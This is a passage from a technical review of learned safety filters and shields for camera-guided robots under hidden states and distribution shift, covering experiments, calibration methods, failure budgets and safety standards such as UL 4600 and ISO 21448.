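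The approximation can be good when the images show everything relevant. For a simulated car and a fixed round obstacle, the researchers could compute the exact answer. Across 250 starting states in which safety was possible, the image-based fallback kept the car safe in 240, compared with 246 for a fallback that learned from the true state. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others. It knocked a block over in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and in 20% with it.

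For the hardware test, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs with a bag of sweets, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. They also trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, so lifting it by the wrong end didn't spill anything. With 15 runs in each condition, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, which corresponds to a drop from 11 to 4.

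Switching to a fallback can also stop the robot from finishing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025), a switching filter prevented every spill in 60 trials, but the arm stalled in 62% of them. This happened partly because the classifier jumps from "safe" to "failed", so the safety value barely distinguishes a slightly risky action from a very safe one until the last moment. The paper's new filter uses a smoother classifier and a safety value trained on both ordinary and fallback actions, and it searches for an acceptable action close to the one the policy proposed. With this filter, the arm completed a safe lift in 80% of trials, up from 38%, again without a spill. The method has no formal guarantee, and it assumes that any failure is visible in the camera image.

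### Hidden heat and hidden rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when the camera misses something important, and distinguishes two problems. An *estimation gap* exists when the observations don't reveal whether the robot is violating the safety constraint now. A *prediction gap* exists when a failure is visible once it has happened, but the observations aren't enough to predict it reliably.

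Both an estimation gap and a prediction gap can occur at the junction. If the robot drives past a thin shelf panel with a person 40 cm away on the other side, it breaks the half-metre rule and nothing in its data shows this, which is an estimation gap. If someone may step out in front of the robot two seconds from now, that is a prediction gap, because the scanner will detect them when they do.

**Wax heating.** To create an estimation gap, the researchers had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C, but the arm's normal policy left the pan in place, so the filter had to lift it in time. One version of the filter used only a colour camera, and the other also used an infrared camera. Each version was tested in 20 trials. The filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 trials (85%).

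The colour-only model's predictions suggest why. On recorded runs held out from training, it wrongly predicted overheating in 14.9% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one example, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan away. If the model predicts the same danger whether the arm lifts the pan or leaves it on the plate, the fallback has no basis for choosing to lift it. The filter may then intervene at a reasonable time but choose an action that doesn't help.

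A simulation by the same researchers shows another effect of an estimation gap. A vehicle stood on a hot surface, and the colour images did not show that it was burnt until it had left. The colour-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the hot surface, where it overheated but never looked burnt. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive it off in time.

**Rice pouring.** The researchers created a prediction gap by using an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. Spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. The camera could see spilled rice but not the bottle's contents, while a touch sensor on the gripper gave some information about whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials, a policy with no filter tipped a full bottle. The colour-only model gave a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model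 with touch did so for only one.

### Measuring how much the images reveal

To detect an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues use *mutual information*, which measures how much an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about a label $Y$. Here, the label is "safe" or "unsafe". They divide the result by the uncertainty that existed before the observation:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y|X)}{H(Y)}.$$

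$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty, and $H(Y|X)$ is the entropy that remains after the observation. A result of 1 means the observation fully determines whether the state is safe, and 0 means it gives no information about safety. The researchers estimate the value by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output.

| Sensors | Wax: information | Wax: accuracy | Rice: information | Rice: accuracy |
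|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 | 99.4% |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 | 83.8% |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 | 99.5% |

Accuracy can be misleading when few images are unsafe. If 10% of images are unsafe, a classifier that labels every image "safe" is 90% accurate, which beats the colour camera's 87% for wax, but it provides no information. The mutual-information measure makes this weakness much easier to notice.

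However, it does not detect prediction gaps. The colour camera scores 0.962 for rice because it shows clearly whether a spill has already happened. To find these gaps, the researchers compared the models' forecasts with what happened later. Overall accuracy was again misleading, at 98.2% for the colour-only model and 98.5% for the one with touch. In the few cases where the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

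The researchers set aside 40 runs for the wax estimate and used only four of them for the final evaluation. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a low value could mean that the images lack the information, that the encoder discarded it, or that a linear classifier can't extract it.

### Two remedies and what they cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a new world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. After training, the robot no longer needs the infrared camera. PIGDreamer similarly uses extra sensors during training.

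The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so by the zero-failure rule its failure rate is below about 14% with 95% confidence. The new encoder's output contained no more information about the current temperature than before, with a score of 0.15, but the model got better at predicting how actions affect the temperature. It learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk of overheating, which is true at any temperature.

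The filter without an infrared camera still did not reliably lift the pan at the right time. It intervened at about 67°C on average (converted from the brightness of the infrared image), with a standard deviation of 4°C. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at about 71°C, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. Intervening early is usually safe but can interrupt the job before the wax has melted. With a standard deviation of 4°C, some interventions may also have come too late.

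For the rice, the researchers left the model unchanged and used conformal prediction to set the failure probability at which the filter intervenes. They calibrated this threshold on the 50 recorded spills, aiming for the filter to accept at most 12% of spill-causing actions. The threshold is the sixth-lowest failure probability that the model assigned to the action sequences that caused those spills. It was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model, which tended to underestimate the risk of failure. Whenever the predicted probability reached the threshold, the arm held still.

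| Filter | Spilled from a full bottle | Allowed to pour from an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials. Both filters spilled about as often as the calibration allows, but the colour-only filter rarely allowed the harmless movement. It allowed pouring about equally often from full and empty bottles. Both give it the same observations, just as the robot's observations are the same whether the hidden person is on its left or right. A filter with no information about the contents can therefore reduce spills only by blocking pours from empty bottles as often as from full ones. To reduce the spill rate to 1%, it would have to block about 99% of harmless pours. Calibrating it to that rate would also require at least 99 recorded spills.

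### When safe and unsafe states share a latent value

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies this trade-off for latent states in general. An encoder can give the same latent value to a safe state and an unsafe one. A filter that uses only the latent value and the proposed action must then accept the action in both states or refuse it in both.

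Suppose the junction team has recorded 1,100 occasions on which the robot kept driving, 1,000 of them safe and 100 unsafe. The team sorts them into three groups by their latent values.

| Group of similar latent values | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 600 | 0 |
| Shelf at the corner | 300 | 20 |
| Person in view | 100 | 80 |

If the filter makes one decision for each group, it has three sensible options. It can accept everything. It can refuse only when a person is in view, which blocks 10% of the safe cases and still accepts 20% of the unsafe ones. Or it can refuse both when a person is in view and at every shelf, which blocks all the unsafe cases in the data but also 40% of the safe ones.

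That 40% is the *overlap*, the share of safe cases grouped with at least one unsafe case. Mootz and colleagues use the argument in the example to prove that a filter with one decision per group must refuse at least this share of the safe cases if it refuses every recorded unsafe one. Their groups, which they call cells, contain cases with similar latent values and similar actions, because exact values almost never repeat in real data.

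Larger cells tend to give a larger overlap, because a single unsafe case counts against every safe case in its cell. A real filter usually has a classifier that takes the exact latent value as input and can separate cases within a cell. The overlap is therefore a way to compare encoders at the same cell size, not a strict limit on every filter. But no classifier can separate two states that have exactly the same latent value.

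### Missing from the sensor or discarded by the encoder

Suppose that in the 20 unsafe cases at the shelf, a hidden person cast a shadow on the floor, which the camera recorded but the encoder discarded. An encoder that kept this information could split the 320 shelf cases into 290 without a shadow, all safe, and 30 with one, of which 10 are safe and 20 unsafe. The overlap would fall from 40% to 11%.

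If the person casts no shadow and the images are identical with and without them, no encoder can tell the two cases apart. Mootz and colleagues state this as a proposition that two states with the same observation always have the same latent value. A new encoder can recover information that the old one discarded, but information the camera never recorded has to come from a new sensor, a different viewpoint or a useful earlier observation.

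Encoders discard information because their training may not require it. Many world models learn to predict their own next latent state, and they can do this well without representing a small obstacle.

To test how often this happens, Mootz and colleagues used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block at a random position. The block was visible in the camera images but had no effect on the ball's position and speed readings. They compared three existing designs, which differ in how they use the "safe" and "unsafe" labels:

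- The *planner's encoder* belongs to a world model trained without the labels, which are used only to train a classifier on its latent state.
- The *jointly trained encoder* belongs to a world model that also learns to predict the labels.
- The *separate safety encoder* learns from the labels alone and runs beside an unchanged world model.

They calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

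| Measure | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs decided correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the cause | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

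The planner's encoder discarded the block almost completely, although the block was in every pair of images. The filter still met its 2% limit because that limit is an average over all unsafe actions, most of which involved the maze walls. For a hazard that the latent state didn't represent, the rate was more than seven times as high.

With the separate safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of episodes that ended in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. But 6% of episodes still ended in contact with a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters, which stopped the ball much more often.

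These results come from one simulated maze. A filter with the same kind of classifier and the full true state refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate safety encoder, so the encoder isn't the only cause of the unnecessary refusals. Part of the difference between designs may therefore come from how easily a small classifier can use each latent state. In the goal test, the design with the separate encoder also used a different classifier from the other two designs. The calibration used random pushes, so the 2% limit doesn't strictly apply to the actions a planner chooses.

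### Filters that also avoid unfamiliar situations

A world model can fail even when the camera shows everything, because its training data may not include the situation. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that has never entered a certain forbidden area. When the world model predicts the result of driving in, its predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction will treat the forbidden area as safe.

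Their method, UNISafe, adds a second kind of failure. It trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much their predictions differ. The networks tend to agree on situations like those in the training data and disagree elsewhere. If their disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the filter treats the predicted situation as a failure. The combined failure measure is

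$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. The filter then computes a safety value from this measure, so the fallback steers away from unfamiliar situations in advance.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out runs. It limits how often the filter classifies familiar runs as unfamiliar, but not how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none. In a simulated driving test, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but 43% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

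Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
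| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe allowed a third fewer failures than the filter for known failures, but it overrode five times as many actions, and one attempt in five still ended in a failure. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures did.

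UNISafe doesn't close the gaps that Kim and colleagues found, because a situation can be familiar even when something important is hidden. An opaque bottle looks familiar whether it is full or empty. If half the bottles in the training data were full, all the networks will learn that tipping one causes a spill about half the time. Their predictions agree, so the filter has no basis for treating the bottle as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues subtract this kind of uncertainty, which they attribute partly to partial observability, because including it made the filter too cautious. In the block test, a version that didn't separate it out had slightly fewer failures, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

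Averaging the safety value over possible outcomes can make this worse. Suppose pouring has a safety value of 1 if the bottle is empty and −0.5 if it is full. If both are equally likely, the average is 0.25. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would let the robot pour, despite a 50% chance of spilling the rice. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a filter could be made more cautious by using the worst of several sampled predictions instead. This would help only if the model's samples included the full bottle.

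A conformal guarantee for one part of a safety filter doesn't automatically apply to the whole filter. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), a user gives the filter a picture of what to avoid, such as objects swept into the wrong part of a table. Conformal prediction sets how similar a situation must be to the picture to count as a failure. The filter applies the same threshold to its safety value, which comes from reinforcement learning and was not part of the calibration. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the learning errors are small. Kim and colleagues avoid this assumption by calibrating the number that determines whether the filter intervenes, but their method needs recorded failures.

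### Predicting the probability of a failure from images

A probability of failure is often more useful than a yes-or-no decision, because the acceptable risk depends on the job. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use a robot's recent camera images to estimate the probability that it will be safe a given number of steps later. They don't change the robot's controller.

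One study compared networks that predict safety directly from images with networks that first forecast future images or latent states and then evaluate their safety. The tests used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical race cars steered by camera. The networks that forecast first were better at predicting safety far into the future. At that range, estimating a calibrated probability of safety was also easier than predicting a definite "safe" or "unsafe" label.

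To calibrate the probabilities, the researchers sort the predictions into groups of equal size. They repeatedly draw samples from each group and compare the average predicted probability with the share of cases that were actually safe. A conformal quantile of the differences gives the group's error margin $c$. A prediction of 90% with $c$ = 4 percentage points becomes an interval from 86% to 94%.

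The interval describes the average of a group of similar predictions rather than a particular run. Suppose a person is hidden at the junction in 2% of crossings, those are the unsafe ones, and the images never show which they are. A predictor that always outputs "98% safe" is perfectly calibrated. That figure can help a team decide whether to use the robot, but the robot can't use it to identify the crossings where it should brake.

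The approach also tries to handle distribution shift. Forecast images tend to be distorted, which can mislead a network trained on real ones. For each new image, the method makes several altered copies, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It then adjusts the network slightly, without new labels, so that its answers for the copies become more confident and agree with one another. Mao and colleagues report that this kept accuracy high under distribution shift and substantially reduced the false positive rate.

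Confident and consistent answers can still be wrong. If a shelf hides a person, cropping the image won't reveal them, and the adjustment may only make the network more confident that the aisle is empty. Mao and colleagues expect the predicted probabilities to become less certain and the intervals wider in situations unlike any in the training data. But the margins come from earlier data, so an unfamiliar situation gets a wide interval only if its predicted probability falls in a group that already had large errors.

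## What dropping both assumptions together requires

Suppose one aisle at the junction leads to an open loading bay, and it starts to rain. People come inside to stay dry, so someone is behind the shelf in 4% of crossings instead of 2%. Drops on the scanner's window also lower its chance of detecting that person from 80% to 40%. The false alarm rate stays at 1%.

| Conditions | Chance of a hidden person after an empty reading | Readings that raise an alarm |
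|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.41% | 2.6% |
| More hidden people only | 0.83% | 4.2% |
| Worse scanner only | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Both, as in the rain | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The two changes multiply each other's effect on risk, so the risk after an empty reading is six times as high as in dry weather. But their effects on the alarm rate cancel out. A monitor that counted alarms would eventually detect either change alone, but it would have almost no chance of detecting both together.

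Methods for hidden states measure the sensor's errors under one set of conditions, here dry weather, and assume those errors stay the same. Methods for distribution shift usually depend on observing what has shifted. Rahaman and colleagues, for example, match their calibration data to a measured parameter such as traffic density. If the robot counted the people behind the shelf with its own scanner, it would find them in 1.6% of crossings in either kind of weather, because 2% × 80% equals 4% × 40%.

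In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) distinguish two kinds of shift that affect a sensor model. Control-based shift occurs when a new policy takes the robot to different states, such as along a new route to the junction, but the probability of each observation in a given state stays the same. Deployment shift changes those probabilities, as when raindrops land on the scanner.

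### A failure budget for one mission

A mission here is one delivery trip through the junction. Suppose the team accepts a 5% chance that the robot breaks the half-metre rule during a mission. The team could divide that 5% as follows.

| Cause of failure | Allowance |
|---|---|
| The estimation error exceeds its margin under calibration conditions | 2% |
| Conditions shift by no more than the allowed distance, which makes large errors more common | 2% |
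| Conditions shift further, and the alarm fails or comes too late | 1% |

By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events don't have to be independent, which matters here because rain makes all three causes more likely. The second line is the $d$ in the $\alpha + d$ bound.

The total also assumes that the fallback works after every alarm. If the alarm sounds in 10% of missions and the fallback fails in 5% of those, the total rises by half a percentage point.

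The shift allowance has to cover people and sensors jointly. Suppose 10% of calibration missions involve a person in a hurry and 10% involve a poor scan, independently, so 1% involve both. After the weather changes, both problems occur in the same 10% of missions. Checking the people and the scanner separately would show no change, because each rate is still 10%. But if the robot fails only when both problems occur, its failure rate has risen from 1% to 10%.

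At 200 missions a day, a 5% limit permits ten violations a day, while a limit of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) permits one every 50 days. Splitting that 0.01% in the same proportions leaves 0.004% for estimation error, 0.004% for shift and 0.002% for missed alarms. Calibration then needs at least 24,999 runs, and the shift may affect no more than one mission in 25,000.

By the zero-failure rule, the team needs about 30,000 missions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. That takes 150 days at 200 missions a day. If it rains one day in ten, showing the same for rainy missions alone takes about four years, and the policy must stay the same throughout.

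A mission counts as free of failures only if someone would have noticed a failure. If the robot's own scanner records the failures and misses half of them, 30,000 missions with no recorded failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000.

### Methods that address both problems

The shields of Carr and colleagues track only which states are possible, so they stay valid if rain makes the scanner miss more people, as long as the model lists a missed person as possible. But allowing for missed people may lead the shields to block every action.

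**Intervals for the sensor's errors.** Scarbro and Mangal use probabilities to make such a shield less restrictive. From recordings labelled with the true state, they compute a confidence interval for the probability of each observation in each state. During operation, the shield keeps an *envelope*, a set that contains every belief consistent with those intervals. It permits an action only if every belief in the envelope assigns probability at least $\beta$ to the states in which a shield with full observability would permit that action.

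If the full-observability shield always keeps the robot in its safe set, as in the paper's tests, the theorem guarantees $H$ safe steps with probability at least $\beta^H$. This guarantee holds with a stated confidence over the labelled data. It also assumes that the robot always has a permitted action, which may be false once it is close to a person who could be on either side.

A run is "stuck" if it ends with no permitted action. The table shows results for runs in which the simulator picked sensor probabilities at random within the intervals, using the threshold that produced the fewest failures for each shield.

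| Shield | Taxiing aircraft: failed | Stuck | Grid with obstacles: failed | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief, from point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| Full envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The envelope reduced failures, but the aircraft completed only 53% of its runs safely and the grid robot 14%. A shield based only on possible states did worse, finding no safe policy for the aircraft and leaving the grid robot stuck in 98% to 99% of runs. Scarbro and Mangal chose the thresholds using the same 200 runs they report, so the reported failure rates are probably slightly too low.

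The certificates were also weak. With $\beta = 0.95$, the aircraft is guaranteed only a 36% probability of staying safe for 20 steps, and 66% of simulated runs had no failures. A 95% guarantee over the same 20 steps would need $\beta$ to be about 0.997, higher than any value tested. Computing the envelope took too much computation for models with 82 and 344 states.

Scarbro and Mangal's intervals, like those of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, cover only errors from limited data, although Scarbro and Mangal present theirs as protection against deployment shift. If the scanner detects 80 of 100 hidden people in dry weather, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%. With 8,000 detections out of 10,000, it runs from 79% to 81%. Neither interval contains the 40% rate in the rain, and the larger sample's narrower interval allows for less change. The tests with the worst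 possible sensor also used only values within the intervals.

**Hidden parameters of the robot's motion.** In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) deal with hidden quantities such as mass and friction by training a set of networks whose outputs can be combined to describe many kinds of dynamics. The robot fits this combination to its recent movements as it moves. A shield then predicts the result of several candidate actions and subtracts an adaptive conformal margin from each predicted safety distance. If any candidate still has a positive distance, the shield picks among the safest. Otherwise, it picks the least unsafe one.

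The researchers trained simulated robots with parameter values between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. The full method had few violations and high rewards on all tasks. Two rival algorithms were similarly safe but earned less, even though they had the advantage of receiving the true parameter values. The method increased the running time by 5% to 45%.

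The theorem limits the average share of unsafe steps to

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the failure probability of the predictions and $\bar\epsilon$ allows for steps at which the shield selects no safe action. With the paper's $\delta$ of 2%, even a shield that always finds a safe action may have 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. The theorem also assumes that each prediction meets its error limit with probability $1-\delta$, whereas adaptive conformal prediction ensures only a long-run average.

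Friction is easier to infer than a person's position because it affects the robot's own movements. The junction robot can detect a wet floor by testing its brakes in an open aisle, but it can't detect a person behind the shelf that way.

*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, by Haoming Jing and Yorie Nakahira, addresses distribution shift caused by the hidden variable itself. The drivers in the logs reacted to something the robot can't observe, and the certificate uses causal reinforcement learning to correct for this. It aims to keep the probability that the robot stays safe for the rest of the run above a chosen level.

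The theory assumes that, given the current visible state, the hidden variable is independent of everything that happened before. This could be true of brief noises that come and go at random, but not of a person who walks behind a shelf and stays there. The correction also assumes that the hidden variable has the same distribution in the logs as in use, and rain would change that distribution. The evidence comes from numerical simulations.

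*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) states the combined problem more generally. The state is hidden, and the disturbances and sensor noise have unknown distributions that may change over time. But the controller checks safety using its learned model's predictions, so if the model's error estimates still reflect dry weather, the computed safety probability will be too high in the rain.

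### What a joint guarantee would need

To guarantee safety at the junction in the rain, the team would need all of the following.

1. **A stated range of conditions that the robot can check.** *When and How Severely* (2026) sets separate limits on sensor noise for six driving scenarios, because a single limit was stricter than necessary in four of them. To use these limits, a car has to recognise its scenario and measure its own sensor noise. A rain gauge on the warehouse roof is easier to check, but doesn't show whether there is water on the scanner.

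2. **Sensors that reveal what safety depends on.** The information measure of Kim and colleagues can show whether camera images distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. The result applies only to the conditions in the labelled data, so the team would have to repeat the test in the rain.

3. **Labels that give the true state.** Jahanshahi and Chen, as well as Scarbro and Mangal, need these for calibration. With someone behind the shelf in 4% of rainy crossings, the team must record about 2,500 such crossings to collect 100 examples. Ceiling cameras could provide the labels, but if the cameras can stay up permanently, the robot should use them directly. On a street, a company may have no such option.

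4. **A limit on the shift, justified by physics or data.** The team can justify limits on how fast people run and how weakly the robot brakes on a wet floor. No physical law limits how often people shelter behind a shelf. The approach of Rahaman and colleagues could match the calibration data to the measured rainfall, but the team would still have to estimate how much behaviour varies at the same rainfall.

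5. **A fallback that works wherever the hidden person is.** At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs a gap of 1.75 metres beyond the half metre to stop, even if the wet floor halves its braking and someone walks straight at it at 1.5 m/s. At its normal 1.5 m/s, it would need 6.75 metres. It can therefore creep forward safely if it gets a clear view behind the shelf from at least 2.25 metres away. Driving six metres at the lower speed adds 8 seconds. The robot doesn't need to know how likely a hidden person is, but its scanner must still detect people in plain view.

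6. **Monitoring of the assumptions themselves.** The safety predictions of Mao and colleagues rely on error margins from earlier data, so a direct check needs new labels. If the scanner detects 11 or fewer of 20 people whom the ceiling cameras saw behind the shelf, the team can conclude that its detection rate has fallen. This rule has a 1% chance of a false alarm at the old 80% rate and a 94% chance of catching a fall to 40%. Finding 20 such people takes about 500 rainy crossings.

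7. **New evidence after each change of policy.** Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collect new runs for every update. Scarbro and Mangal's sensor model can survive a policy change because it describes each state separately. This works only if the states include everything that affects the sensor. If driving faster blurs the scan, speed must be part of the state, and the team needs labelled scans at the new speed.

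The first and fifth requirements seem the most practical today. With both, a robot can follow a speed limit whenever it rains instead of depending on an unreliable estimate of who is behind the shelf.

### How safety standards handle the gap

Companies put automated vehicles on the road without meeting all seven requirements. Safety standards call for them to justify this in a *safety case*. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

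The environment is usually described by an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to work, such as road types, speeds and weather. ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists both the standard and a British guide to using it. An ODD resembles the set of conditions in a robust guarantee, but it normally has no probability distribution, so one fleet could meet rain on 5% of its trips and another with the same ODD on 50%.

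ISO 26262, the older car standard, deals with malfunctions. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that ISO 21448 extends the analysis to hazards from a function that works correctly but is inadequate. The crash in Tempe is an example, since the sensors worked.

ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), developers must use evidence from testing to show that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that they must define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field. This monitoring is important for hidden hazards because a team can't write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of.

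**UL 4600** is an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL (2023) allows a company to exclude a difficult condition from the ODD, but the company must argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a company that excludes snow still has to show that a vehicle caught in unexpected snow can stop in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough for the extra risk to be acceptable.

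The warehouse team could exclude rain in the same way. It would need evidence that the robot recognises rain in time, that it can stop on a wet floor, and that a stopped robot doesn't block an emergency exit.

UL's standard lists the topics that a safety case must cover, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and validation of machine learning. UL's *Intent and key principles* states that the standard does not set pass/fail criteria for safety or acceptable risk levels. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research, which helped develop the standard, told Mobility Engineering. UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

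The main safety claim in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues has two parts. Developers must argue that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it remains safe if it leaves that context. The second part requires evidence that the system recognises the boundary, handles the transition and has a strategy for minimising risk outside it. These three requirements correspond to the monitor, the alarm delay and the fallback in the failure budget. The guidance covers work before deployment and relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe" from another source.

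Which standard applies to a robot depends largely on where it works and who can reach it. ISO 10218-1 covers industrial robots and excludes service robots in places open to the public, while ISO 10218-2 covers the installation and use of industrial robots in work cells (ISO, 2025). Driverless warehouse trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. For service robots, ISO registered the final draft of a revised ISO 13482 in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026.

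### Why a safety case is an argument and not a theorem

The team has to persuade a reviewer that the conditions of its safety case hold in a particular building, which no proof can establish. A conformal bound could support the claim that estimation errors rarely exceed the margin. The team would then need separate evidence, such as weather records, staffing data and labelled checks of the scanner, that future missions resemble the calibration missions.

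Hawkins and colleagues mark the points in an argument that need further evidence of this kind, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. A team can show that it used a careful method and consulted experienced staff, but it can't prove that the list is complete. Two competent reviewers may therefore disagree about the same safety case without either making a logical mistake.

This flexibility lets a safety case combine a proof about braking, a statistical bound on the scanner and a rule that keeps visitors out of the aisle, so no single theorem has to cover all three. But weak evidence can look stronger when it appears in a long document next to a rigorous proof.

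### Whether a weaker, monitored guarantee is enough

Supporters of monitored guarantees can argue that waiting for a complete proof would keep useful robots out of buildings indefinitely, including robots that are safer than the vehicles they would replace. A modest claim with clear conditions is also more useful than a precise failure rate based on false assumptions, because operators know what to check. The available bounds are often much more pessimistic than the results. In the grid with obstacles, Scarbro and Mangal's certificate guaranteed a 28% chance of avoiding failure at a threshold where 94% of simulated runs avoided it.

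Critics can reply that monitoring usually finds a problem only after people have been exposed to it. During the 500 rainy crossings that the labelled check needs, the scanner would miss about 12 of the 20 people behind the shelf. For severe accidents that occur once in 10,000 missions, a monitor may have nothing to count until someone is hurt. The people at the junction may not know they are part of the evidence, and the company that benefits from the robot usually also decides when the evidence is good enough.

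The disagreement depends largely on what happens when the estimate is wrong. If the junction robot drives slowly past the shelf whenever it rains, missing a person should lead to a stop rather than a collision, so the team can collect labelled crossings at little risk and raise the speed later if the data support it. A monitored guarantee seems acceptable there, but it is much harder to defend for a driverless car on a freeway, where driving slowly and stopping are both dangerous and the first sign of a wrong assumption may be a crash.
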